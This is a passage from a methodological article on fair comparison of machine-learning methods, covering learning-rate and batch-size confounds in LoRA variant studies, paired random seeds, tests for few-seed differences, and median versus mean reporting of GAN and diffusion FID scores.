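Lee and colleagues attribute the shift to the curvature of the loss. Along a single direction θ, the loss near its minimum is roughly (λ/2)θ², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so one update with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. Training reaches the minimum in one step when η = 1/λ and moves further away at every step when η is above 2/λ, so higher curvature requires a smaller learning rate.

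On Qwen3-0.6B, the largest curvature at the start of training was about 10 times higher for PiSSA than for plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was 10 times lower. For LoRA-GA and another variant, OLoRA, the curvature was up to 100 times higher, but the best learning rate was only 18 times lower. Curvature at the start therefore predicts the direction of the shift in the best learning rate better than the size of that shift, perhaps because the curvature changes during training.

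### An 11-point lead that disappeared

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, tested 20 variants and found the same pattern on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. At a learning rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA solved 64.06% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and plain LoRA solved 52.82%. At 0.0001, plain LoRA reached 75.51%. The best score of any variant at any rate was 75.59%, a difference of one question in 1,319. They point out that LoRA-GA's first gradients are about 100 times larger than LoRA's. At a very low learning rate, LoRA has barely begun to learn when training ends, so LoRA-GA's 11-point lead is mostly due to the rate being too low for LoRA.

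Like the learning rate, the scaling factor α can produce such a lead. In a further test at rank 128, He and colleagues ran plain LoRA with two values of α, either of which a paper could have used for its baseline. LoRA-GA beat LoRA with α = 16 at five of six learning rates, by 8.8 points at 0.00001, but its best score was four questions lower (75.82% against 76.12%). It trailed LoRA with α = 256, which follows the common rule of setting α to twice the rank, by 1.4 points at 0.00001, and its best score was 0.75 points lower.

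Even the same learning rate can affect two methods differently. A variant called LoRA+ trains *B* at 16 times the rate of *A*, so at the same nominal rate *B* learns much faster than in plain LoRA. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, LoRA+ was 11 points ahead of plain LoRA at a rate of 0.000001 and 33 points behind at 0.0005. After tuning, it was about one point behind. HiRA, which needs unusually high rates, shows the opposite pattern. It was 17 points behind plain LoRA at 0.00001 and 36 points ahead at 0.001, but the tuned scores were almost equal (79.57 and 79.66).

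The same GLUE results contain a case that looks like example 2. A variant called RaSA beat LoRA at only three of seven learning rates, but its best average was higher, 81.37 against 79.66. More than half of that lead comes from one small task, WNLI, on which RaSA scored 56.34, exactly the score of many models whose training had collapsed. The rest depends on whether each method must use the same learning rate for all nine tasks. The averages reported by He and colleagues do use a single rate, and LoRA's average at 0.0005 suffered because it failed completely on one task. If each method may use its best rate for each task, LoRA averages 85.1 on the eight tasks other than WNLI and RaSA 84.9. All these figures come from single runs, which is enough to trust a gap of 17 or 36 points but not one of 0.2.

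### Batch size and rank

PiSSA and MiLoRA are based on opposite ideas about which components of *W* to train, yet their original papers both reported gains on what seemed to be the same benchmarks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, traced the contradiction to the batch size. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B at a range of batch sizes, searching for the learning rate again at each one. PiSSA did better than MiLoRA with large batches and worse with small ones, and the original MiLoRA experiments had used smaller batches than the original PiSSA experiments. When each method used its own best batch size, plain LoRA beat both on mathematics.

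A shared learning rate can also distort findings that aren't about which method is best. In *subliminal learning*, a language model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. For example, a model trained on number sequences written by another model that "loves" cats may start to name the cat as its favourite animal. An earlier study that used the same learning rate for every LoRA rank found the effect strongest at middle ranks. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank and found that the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Low ranks needed higher learning rates in this set-up, so the shared rate had probably left the low-rank models undertrained. The paper chose the rate at which each model showed the preference most strongly, so its results show how strong the effect can get at each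 rank rather than how strong it usually is.

### Transformer modifications under one recipe

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran the largest comparison at shared settings in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They tested more than 40 published changes to text transformers, training nearly all of them with the optimiser and settings of T5, an existing transformer. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

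Narang and colleagues made two exceptions to the shared recipe. The first was for Rezero and Fixup, which did badly with T5's optimiser and were given a different one with its own learning rates. Both still ended with a higher loss than the baseline (1.939 and 2.067 against 1.838). The second was for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Its loss early in training was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Of 25 new configurations, only two did better than the original, and the best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap. The successful configurations cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, so the improvement came from changing the architecture as well as from tuning it.

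Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the settings fixed. They argued that a truly useful change should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic", and that if settings were the problem, at least a few methods should have happened to work well with the shared ones. The first argument sets a fair standard for a change that people will adopt without retuning, but a comparison at one setting gives only one value of Δ(*h*), so it can't show whether the change works across settings. The second argument is weaker still, because T5 is itself a fairly standard transformer, and its settings probably suited the baseline better than most of the modifications.

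The modifications that helped were mostly small changes (such as a new activation function), methods that added parameters or computation, or methods invented in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues concluded that improvements often fail to carry over to other codebases and tasks. An interaction with the hyperparameters would produce much the same pattern, since small changes should move the best setting least, and methods from the same codebase were probably developed with similar settings. The study cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that most of the changes were not worth adding to the T5 recipe as it stood.

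Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every method. Only two modifications improved on the baseline by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests. When one of them, HybridNorm, was tried in a model of 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three runs shortly after the learning rate peaked.

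Zhao and colleagues defend the fixed recipe as a way to avoid confusing gains from a method with gains from tuning it. They acknowledge that the recipe puts some methods at a disadvantage and that a different one might have stabilised the models that failed. A lower peak learning rate is an obvious thing to try for HybridNorm. The result shows that HybridNorm is unsafe to add to this recipe at 3 billion parameters, but it may still work at that size with a different recipe.

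### The case for each design

Many people will add a modification to an existing recipe without retuning, given that 46 of the 64 LoRA papers did not tune the learning rate even for publication. The paired design measures the results those people will get, and it takes less compute than tuning every method. Each of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models took about 16 hours to train on eight processors, and trying five learning rates for every method would have taken five times as much compute.

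A paired design that covers several settings also measures how robust each variant is to the choice of setting, which a best score hides. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, PiSSA still solved about 27% of both the mathematics and the programming problems at a learning rate of 0.0011, while every other method fell to almost zero on at least one of the two. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a similar difference between language model architectures. Standard softmax attention depended most on a good learning rate, and linear attention, which needs less compute, coped better with rates that were too high.

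The unpaired design measures how well a method can perform, and it is the only fair choice when the two methods clearly need different settings. In the same study of attention, models trained with the optimiser Muon did best at a learning rate of about 0.0003, while linear-attention models trained with AdamW, a more common optimiser, did best at 0.001, so any shared rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Some hyperparameters cannot be shared because the baseline has no equivalent, such as the number of repetitions in a Universal Transformer.

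An advantage found at common settings can survive retuning. *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures* (2026) compares a new activation function, the simple function that a network applies to each number between layers, with ten others. The researchers first compared the functions at common settings, then tuned each one separately for each of 16 combinations of architecture and data set. To save computation, they tried 15 settings in short single runs and trained the chosen one for longer with five seeds. The new function still had the highest mean accuracy in 11 of the 16 combinations and came second in four.

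## What is gained by running both methods with the same random seeds?

The paired and unpaired designs differ in whether both methods use the same setting. Either design can also use *seed pairing*, in which the researcher runs both methods with seed 1, both with seed 2 and so on, and takes the difference between the two scores within each seed. Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same settings in their paired design, but compared medians over five seeds rather than taking differences within each seed. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) tuned each method separately and then ran the tuned methods with the same three seeds.

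Seed pairing is useful because a lucky seed may help both methods. If seed 2 lowers FID by one point for both the baseline and the modification, the difference between them stays the same.

### The variance of a difference

Let *A* and *B* be the two methods' scores with the same seed, σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> their standard deviations over seeds, and ρ the correlation between them. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which the scores differ from their own means. Then

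$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2]=\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\mathbb{E}[b^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[ab]=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

The last step uses the definition of correlation, by which E[*ab*] = ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>. If the seeds are independent, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. Averaging over *n* seeds divides the variance by *n*. *FlowCred* (2026), a method for training text-to-video models, relies on the same formula when it compares candidates by the rewards of videos generated from shared seeds.

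If both methods have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the mean difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*, so the number of seeds needed is proportional to 1 − ρ. The table assumes σ = 0.5 FID points, close to the 0.44 that Dufour and colleagues found between retrained copies of one diffusion model.

| ρ | Standard deviation of one difference | Seeds for a standard error of 0.1 | Seeds for a 95% interval of ±0.2 |
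|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 75 | 75 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 25 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 3 | 5 |

Each seed requires two training runs, so a correlation of 0.95 reduces the number of runs needed from about 100 to 10 or fewer. The values in the last column are higher at small *n* because the researcher must estimate the standard deviation from the same few differences, which makes the interval wider.

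Averaging the differences within each seed gives the same mean difference as subtracting one method's average from the other's. Only the standard error depends on the calculation, and it has to be computed from the differences within each seed. Separate error bars for each method can overlap heavily even when one method performs better with every seed.

Pairing also gains little when one method varies much more than the other. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) tested a procedure that regularly rescales pairs of weight matrices in a language model, bringing their sizes closer together without changing the model's output. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With the optimiser Lion and seven shared seeds, the standard deviation of perplexity in ordinary training was 0.39 for the baseline and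 0.58 for the modification. The differences between the two methods on the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.70 for independent seeds, which implies a correlation of about 0.96.

Kim then started both methods from deliberately unbalanced weights. The standard deviation of perplexity rose to 25.20 for the baseline and fell to 0.09 for the modification, and the differences had a standard deviation of 25.17. Pairing gained almost nothing, and even a perfect correlation would have reduced the standard deviation of the differences only to 25.11. The modified runs all ended at nearly the same perplexity, so subtracting them could remove almost none of the baseline's variation.

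### What a shared seed really shares

Two runs can share any of the random draws controlled by a training or sampling seed, such as the initial weights or the starting noise for generation. In Kim's experiments, the shared draws included those for *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step.

Giving both programs the same seed does not guarantee that they start with the same weights or see the images in the same order. A random number generator produces one stream of numbers, and each random choice takes the next numbers from it. Suppose the stream begins 0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and each of two layers takes two numbers as its initial weights. The baseline's second layer starts with 0.1 and 0.6. If the modification draws one extra number after the first layer, its second layer starts with 0.6 and 0.9. Every later draw from that stream shifts too, including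 those that set the order of the images.

Self-modulation would cause this problem because it adds small networks between the generator's layers. The two versions could have the same seed but share almost none of their random draws, and ρ would be close to zero. To avoid this, a researcher can use a separate random number generator for each purpose, or copy the baseline's initial weights into the modified network and draw the new weights separately. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had trouble separating these draws in the software of the time but still advise pairing when in doubt.

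*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that pairing can also add noise, because paired differences are noisier than independent ones when the correlation is negative. Pairing helps only if the two methods are positively correlated on the particular score being compared. Hardware rounding also limits how high that correlation can be. Dufour and colleagues' figures for rounding and retraining suggest that even a modification with no effect would correlate with the baseline at about 0.99 rather than 1.

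Sharing part of the training can raise the correlation further. Kim trained one network per seed for 10,000 steps, copied it, and continued the copies for 5,000 steps under different conditions. Across seeds, final perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.25 both in the untouched copies and in the copies that Kim unbalanced and then rebalanced, but the difference between the two copies from the same seed had a standard deviation of only 0.008. However, such an experiment tests the modification only in the last part of training.

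### Seven optimisers on four diffusion tasks

Bolatov and colleagues' benchmark shows what seed pairing can do after separate tuning. It compares AdamW, which diffusion researchers mostly use, with six other optimisers (algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates). The four tasks are text8 (Wikipedia text, one character at a time), QM9 (small molecules written as strings of symbols), LM1B (sentences from the news) and CelebA-64 (small photographs of faces). For text and molecules, the diffusion process masks or replaces symbols instead of adding noise to pixels.

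Bolatov and colleagues gave each optimiser 100 trials on text8 and QM9, and 50 on LM1B and CelebA-64. A sequential search chose the learning rate, weight decay and gradient clipping from a largely shared grid, along with the hyperparameters specific to each optimiser. Each trial ran for at most 20% of the full training length, and unpromising trials were stopped early. If the best value lay at the edge of the grid, the researchers generally widened the grid and searched again, although ten of the final choices are still at an edge. They then trained each winning setting at full length with three seeds and reported the score at the end of training, not the best score along the way.

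The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds. Lower is better in every column. Bold marks a score better than AdamW's by more than twice the standard error of the paired difference, and italics mark a score worse by more than the same amount.

| Optimiser | text8, bits per character | QM9, perplexity | LM1B, perplexity | CelebA-64, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8154 ± 0.0053 | 2.072 ± 0.013 | 68.2 ± 0.8 | 6.88 ± 0.71 |
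| MARS-M | 1.8072 ± 0.0089 | *2.076 ± 0.014* | **62.2 ± 0.4** | 6.32 ± 0.62 |
| SOAP | 1.8073 ± 0.0100 | **2.066 ± 0.013** | *69.5 ± 1.5* | *10.52 ± 1.41* |
| Muon | 1.8126 ± 0.0040 | **2.069 ± 0.014** | **61.6 ± 0.5** | *8.58 ± 0.99* |
| Lion | *1.8509 ± 0.0064* | **2.068 ± 0.014** | diverged | *11.52 ± 3.37* |
| MARS | *1.8526 ± 0.0042* | *2.074 ± 0.013* | **66.6 ± 0.6** | *12.01 ± 1.70* |
| Schedule-Free | *1.9187 ± 0.0012* | *2.085 ± 0.011* | *101.5 ± 5.3* | *15.33 ± 1.54* |

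No optimiser won on every task, and QM9 and LM1B were the only tasks where any of them beat AdamW by the rule. The large gains on LM1B are provisional, because training covered only 3% of the usual number of steps and the leading models were still improving. Lion broke down on LM1B with two of the three seeds when the training objective changed halfway through training. Muon and MARS-M had a narrower search on CelebA-64 than the researchers intended, so their FIDs there may make them look worse than they are. Each optimiser also had only one search per task, and three seeds at the chosen setting can't measure how much a second search would have changed the result.

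On QM9, three optimisers beat AdamW by 0.003 to 0.006, or 0.1% to 0.3%, while the standard deviation over seeds was about 0.013. The table's means and standard deviations alone would not separate the seven optimisers. The differences are detectable because the seed moved all seven scores together. Muon's difference from AdamW was 2.4 times its standard error, which implies a standard error of about 0.0013 and a correlation of about 0.99 between the two optimisers' scores. With independent seeds, the standard error would have been about 0.011, nearly four times the difference. Part of the shared movement may come from the evaluation, which estimates perplexity using 32 random noise levels. If the seed also fixes those levels, it shifts every optimiser's score in the same direction.

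On text8, MARS-M and SOAP were ahead of AdamW by 0.008 bits per character, or about 0.45%. That is a larger relative gain than any on QM9, but neither passed the rule. MARS-M missed the threshold, so its correlation with AdamW across seeds must have been below about 0.6. MARS was worse than AdamW by 0.037 bits per character, or 59 standard errors, which implies a correlation close to 1. MARS is AdamW with an added correction, whose strength the search had set to just 0.003, and the same seeds would be expected to affect similar methods in more similar ways. However, three seeds are too few to measure a correlation well.

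### Two standard errors with three seeds

Bolatov and colleagues call a difference *resolved* if it exceeds twice its standard error. With many seeds, this rule would produce a false positive about 5% of the time. With three seeds, the standard error is itself so uncertain that the ratio *t* of the mean difference to its standard error is often large by chance. If the differences are normally distributed, *t* follows a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the two-sided *p*-value is

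$$p=1-\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+2}}.$$

| Ratio *t* | Two-sided *p*, three seeds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.18 | the threshold |
| 2.2 | 0.16 | Lion on CelebA-64 |
| 2.4 | 0.14 | Muon on QM9 |
| 4.3 | 0.05 | |
| 26 | 0.0015 | Muon on LM1B |
| 59 | 0.0003 | MARS on text8 |

If all the optimisers were equally good, 18% of comparisons would still meet the rule for being resolved, or about 4 of the 23 that did not involve a breakdown. In fact 19 met it, so most of those differences are probably real. Correcting for all 23 comparisons raises the required ratio to about 21, which the two largest ratios exceed. The ratios of 2.2 and 2.4, which Bolatov and colleagues describe as marginal, are weak evidence. Three more seeds could settle Muon's result on QM9. If the mean and standard deviation of the differences stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 3.4, well above the 2.57 needed with six seeds.

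Pairing did not help for Lion on CelebA-64. The ratio of 2.2 implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 3.65, slightly more than the 3.44 expected from independent seeds. The correlation across these three seeds was therefore negative, at about −0.3, which could easily be chance.

Pairing makes small differences easier to detect, but not more important. Muon's lead on QM9 is 0.14%, and perplexity was not a reliable guide to the quality of the generated molecules. Schedule-Free had the worst perplexity of the seven optimizers but the best Fréchet ChemNet Distance, a counterpart of FID for molecules.

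### Sharing the sampling noise

Some modifications change only how a trained model generates images. Both versions then use the same trained network, so the remaining noise comes from sampling. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) studies one such modification. In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, the network predicts a velocity, which is the speed and direction in which a noisy image should move towards a finished one. The modification multiplies this velocity by a constant called the gain.

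To see how much FID varies by chance, Saied and Fleuret generated two independent sets of 50,000 images from one model at one gain. The FIDs were 12.5 and 12.7, so with independent noise, a difference of 0.2 between two gains could be due to chance. They therefore paired their comparisons, giving both versions the same class labels, the same starting noise and the same random numbers at each sampling step. At 50 steps, one of their networks had an FID of 13.2 with a gain of 1.075 and 16.7 with an alternative correction. The difference was 3.5, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 3.7. If FID has a standard deviation of 0.14 between independent image sets, as in Dufour and colleagues' experiments, the interval without pairing would be about ±0.4 instead of ±0.15. A difference of 3.5 would be clear with or without pairing, but one of 0.2 or 0.3 would be clear only with it.

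If the modification requires retraining, sharing sampling noise does not remove the larger differences between training seeds, though it may still help a little with diffusion models. Bolatov and colleagues gave the same starting noise to models trained with each of seven optimisers and got nearly identical faces. GAN training does not tie a particular *z* to a particular image, so sharing noise helps much less when comparing two separately trained GANs.

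### Tests for a handful of differences

Researchers commonly use four tests for paired differences. The *t-test* divides the mean difference by its standard error and assumes that the differences are roughly normal. The *sign test* counts how many differences favour each method, regardless of size. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of those that favour each method. The *permutation test* reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

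With *n* differences there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of signs, so the sign, Wilcoxon and permutation tests can't give a two-sided *p*-value below 2/2<sup>n</sup>, however large the effect. The t-test has no such limit, but with few seeds it requires a higher ratio of mean difference to standard error to reach significance.

| Pairs | Lowest two-sided *p*: sign, Wilcoxon, permutation | Ratio needed for *p* = 0.05: t-test |
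|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 2.57 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.26 |

Kim ran into this limit with three seeds. Starting from unbalanced weights, the baseline ended at perplexities of 56, 113 and 61, while the modification ended at 24 every time. Few would doubt that effect, but the sign, Wilcoxon and permutation tests all give *p* = 0.25. The t-test gives 0.10, because the one very large difference raises the standard error as well as the mean. Kim later used seven seeds with a gentler version of the modification. This version beat the baseline with all seven, so the permutation test gave its lowest possible two-sided *p*-value, 0.016.

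The tests can also give different results on the same data. Suppose that seven seeds give differences of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and −0.1. The *p*-value is 0.007 with the t-test, 0.031 with the Wilcoxon and permutation tests, and 0.125 with the sign test. If the last difference is +9 instead, because a baseline run failed, the modification does better with every seed. The *p*-value then falls to 0.016 with the other three tests but rises to 0.20 with the t-test. With five seeds or fewer, only the t-test can reach 0.05, and there are too few values to check its assumption of normality. Printing every difference is more informative than any of these *p*-values.

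Pairing has a disadvantage when there are few seeds. A paired t-test on *n* seeds has *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, while an unpaired test on the same runs has 2*n* − 2 and so reaches significance at a lower *t*-statistic. If both methods' scores vary equally, pairing gives a narrower 95% interval only when the correlation between them is above about 0.58 with three seeds, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten. The smallest possible *p*-value is also lower for an unpaired permutation test than for a paired one, at 0.1 with three runs per method and 0.008 with five, because there are more ways to divide the runs into two groups than to swap scores within pairs. The researcher should choose between the paired and unpaired tests before seeing the scores, since picking whichever gives the lower *p*-value would produce more false positives.

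## Why take the median over random seeds, and what does it hide?

Pairing seeds cancels only the luck that two methods share, so researchers still have to summarise several runs of each method. Many GAN studies used the median. Kurach and colleagues took the median of five runs at each setting because the results depended on the initial weights, and Chen and colleagues did the same.

Taking the median makes sense because GAN training sometimes fails outright. A run that has learned almost nothing can have an FID of 200 or 300 where a good run has 25, and one such run dominates the mean. Suppose five runs end at 24, 25, 26, 27 and 200. The mean is 60.4, which is far from every run's score, and the median is 26. If the failed run had ended at 400, the mean would be 100.4 and the median would still be 26.

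### What the median costs

If no run fails and the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the median is noisier than the mean. The standard deviation of the mean of five runs is σ/√5 ≈ 0.45σ, and that of the median is about 0.54σ. The median of seven runs (0.46σ) is about as precise as the mean of five.

The larger cost appears when runs do fail. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the median of five shows the problem only when at least three fail, which happens with probability

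$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}.$$

| Failure rate *p* | At least one of five runs fails | At least three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 32% |

If a method fails on two in five seeds, the median of five runs will still look healthy in about two thirds of experiments. When two of the five runs fail, the median is the worst of the three good runs, which is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the typical good run. If the standard deviation of good runs is one FID point, two failures raise the median by less than a point on average.

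Suppose lower scores are better, and one method's runs end at 20, 21, 22, 180 and 200 while another's end at 24, 24, 25, 26 and 27. The medians are 22 and 25, and the means are 88.6 and 25.2. Someone who can train only once should choose the second method. If failed runs can be repeated, the first is probably the better choice, since at a failure rate of 0.4 a good run takes 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 attempts on average.

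### Failed runs in the self-modulation study

In Chen and colleagues' appendix, the tuned median FID for the ResNet with a gradient penalty and the hinge loss on LSUN-Bedroom is 22.62 ± 64.79 with self-modulation and 27.75 ± 1.01 without. The main table shows only the medians, so self-modulation looks clearly better.

The appendix labels the second number "standard error of the median" and gives no formula beside it. Two common ways to compute one lead to similar conclusions here. The normal approximation multiplies the standard deviation of the runs by 1.25/√*n*. An error of 64.79 then implies a standard deviation of about 116, so if four of the runs were near 22.6, the fifth was near 280. The bootstrap repeatedly draws five values from the five runs, with replacement, and measures how much the median varies between draws. Under the same assumption about the other four runs, it puts the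 fifth near 300. If two runs failed instead of one, they were near 230 by the first method and 160 by the second. No more than two can have failed, because the median is good.

So one or two of the five runs almost certainly failed. Each score came from the run's best checkpoint, which means these runs were poor throughout and did not just collapse at the end. The mean FID with self-modulation must have been above 70, compared with about 28 for the baseline.

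The same pattern appears in other models of this type. The table gives all eight combinations that use a ResNet with a gradient penalty.

| Loss, data set | Baseline | Self-modulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, LSUN-Bedroom | 27.75 ± 1.01 | 22.62 ± 64.79 |
| Hinge, CelebA-HQ | 30.02 ± 0.69 | 27.03 ± 0.29 |
| Hinge, CIFAR-10 | 28.14 ± 0.52 | 26.93 ± 13.52 |
| Hinge, ImageNet | 86.23 ± 1.34 | 78.31 ± 0.96 |
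| Non-saturating, LSUN-Bedroom | 36.79 ± 0.25 | 25.30 ± 1.21 |
| Non-saturating, CelebA-HQ | 33.72 ± 0.78 | 26.65 ± 13.16 |
| Non-saturating, CIFAR-10 | 28.61 ± 0.27 | 26.74 ± 0.42 |
| Non-saturating, ImageNet | 98.38 ± 1.48 | 85.67 ± 11.94 |

Self-modulation has the better median in all eight cases, but in four of them its standard error is above 10, while the baseline's never exceeds 1.5. If a single bad run caused each of these four large standard errors, the mean would favour the baseline in three of them, all except ImageNet.

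This evidence is only suggestive, because four failures in 40 runs against none in 40 would happen by chance about 12% of the time if both methods were equally reliable. Chen and colleagues also chose the setting with the lowest median, which may have contributed to the failures. That rule does not penalise failures, so a safer setting with a slightly higher median may have been available.

With spectral normalisation, the largest standard error is 2.72 for self-modulated models and 6.82 for baselines. The failures therefore seem to come from the gradient penalty, which Kurach and colleagues also found could help without making training stable. Spectral normalisation gave the best score on every data set, so the failures don't affect the models a researcher would most likely choose. But they weaken the claim that self-modulation can go into any GAN without further tuning, because the 30 wins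 in 32 and the 124 in 144 both compare medians, which can hide failed runs.

### What to report beside the median

Readers can see what the median hides if the researchers report the score of every run, which takes one line for five seeds. Otherwise, the researchers should report the mean and the number of failed runs alongside the median, and state the FID above which a run counts as failed. They should fix that threshold before they see the scores. Five runs without a failure are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that fails 45% of the time will still produce that result one time in 20.

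Some measures of stability leave out failures too. Kurach and colleagues judged stability by how much FID varied among the best 5% of their trained models, a group that excludes failed runs. The choice of checkpoint also matters. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), the best results came from letting training collapse at a late stage, when the model was already good. Such a run is a success if researchers score its best checkpoint but a failure if they score its last. The paper gives averages with standard deviations over at least three initialisations, for example an FID of 8.7 ± 0.6 for 128 × 128 pixel images.

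*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of thorough reporting. It compares several ways of questioning an AI judge whose rewards are used to fine-tune a text-to-image model, with 8 to 24 training seeds for most versions. The main score is the percentage of prompts on which an automatic metric prefers the fine-tuned model's image to the original model's. The paper's own method scored 66.4% and a simpler one 55.0%, with standard deviations over seeds of 5.0 and 6.2 points. The 95% interval for the lead ran from 7.3 to 15.5 points. Against a closer rival the lead was 3.4 points, and even with 24 seeds the interval ran from 0.5 to 6.4. With one run of each, a 3.4-point gap would have been well within seed noise, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

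### The FID Lottery: retraining a diffusion model 25 times

Dufour and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of seed noise in diffusion-type models. They trained several hundred copies of SiT, a transformer that generates images by flow matching, on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. The ratio of 3.2 between retraining noise and sampling noise comes from 25 of these copies.

That ratio determines where extra effort should go. Let σ<sub>b</sub> be the standard deviation between retrained networks and σ<sub>w</sub> the standard deviation between samples from one network. An average over *N* networks with *K* sampling seeds each has variance

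$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}.$$

With the measured values of 0.44 and 0.14, ten sampling seeds on one network leave a standard deviation of 0.44 FID points, almost the same as with a single sampling seed. Ten networks with one sampling seed each reduce it to 0.15.

Dufour and colleagues also varied each of the three training draws while holding the other two fixed. Varying only the noise that flow matching adds to the images at every step gave a standard deviation between networks of 0.34, or 77% of the full spread of 0.44. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.29 (67%), and varying only the order of the images gave 0.22 (51%). If the three sources were independent, they would combine to √(0.34² + 0.29² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.50. This is somewhat more than the observed 0.44, and Dufour and colleagues conclude that the sources overlap. The evidence for that is thin, because a standard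 deviation estimated from 25 runs is itself uncertain by about 14%. This uncertainty also makes it unclear whether the training noise matters more than the initial weights. But all three sources clearly matter, so fixing the initial weights alone does not make a run repeatable.

The spread persisted in larger models and with longer training. For each of four model sizes, the table gives the standard deviation between networks as a percentage of the mean FID.

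| Model | Mean FID, 200,000 steps | Spread | Mean FID, 2 million steps | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S | 71.2 | 1.06% | 41.1 | 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 46.2 | 1.05% | 23.3 | 1.24% |
| SiT-L | 28.9 | 1.48% | 14.8 | 1.72% |
| SiT-XL | 27.5 | 1.61% | 14.5 | 1.42% |

Over all sizes and checkpoints, the spread ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.3%. Dufour and colleagues also used guidance and tuned its scale separately for every pair of training and sampling seeds, which lowered the mean FID of the 25 networks from 34.7 to 7.4 and the spread from 1.26% to 0.67%.

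The scores also had no long tail of failures. The best and worst networks were 3.1 to 5.0 standard deviations apart, close to what a normal distribution would give for 19 to 25 runs. For a model like this at a safe learning rate, the mean is a better summary than the median customarily used for GANs, because it is more precise and the median's protection against failed runs is rarely needed.

### Does retraining always matter more than resampling?

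The ratio of 3.2 depends on the score as well as the model. When Dufour and colleagues scored the same 25 networks by other measures, the ratio was 4.8 for a version of FID that uses features from DINOv2, a newer network. It was about 1.1 for precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and 0.28 for recall, a measure of how much of the variety in the real images the model covers. *Prefix-Conditioned Boltzmann Generators* (2026) reports a similar range for a model that generates molecular structures. Retraining moved one score about seven times as much as resampling did, two others twice as much and a fourth by the same amount.

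In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026), drawing new samples from a trained model changed the error more than retraining the model did. Five sets of 1,000 series generated by one small diffusion model had errors between 0.00038 and 0.0017, a more than fourfold spread. The paper therefore takes the median over five sampling seeds. At one setting, a single unusual set made the worst error 31 times the best, but one such outlier has little effect on the median.

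*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the seed used to fine-tune a language model produced variation in scores roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. That error bar reflects only the choice of questions, and is about ±3.4 percentage points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

Retraining can also reverse a small finding. *Can Deep Generative Models Reproduce Non-Stationary Gaussian Random Fields?* (2026) tested whether several generative models reproduce the variance of simulated spatial data. One model's estimate was slightly above the reference value for a single checkpoint but slightly below it on average over five training seeds, so the paper makes no claim about the direction. Its other main findings held after retraining. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) also checked its findings by training each model with three seeds, and the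 differences were large enough that the error bars did not overlap.

When researchers don't retrain a model with several seeds, the usual reason is the compute required. Each run in *ORCA* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, took one to two days on four processors, which was too long for the researchers to repeat over several seeds. They instead computed error bars by resampling the 30,000 images they had already generated, and they correctly describe these as showing sampling uncertainty.

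### How large does an FID gap have to be?

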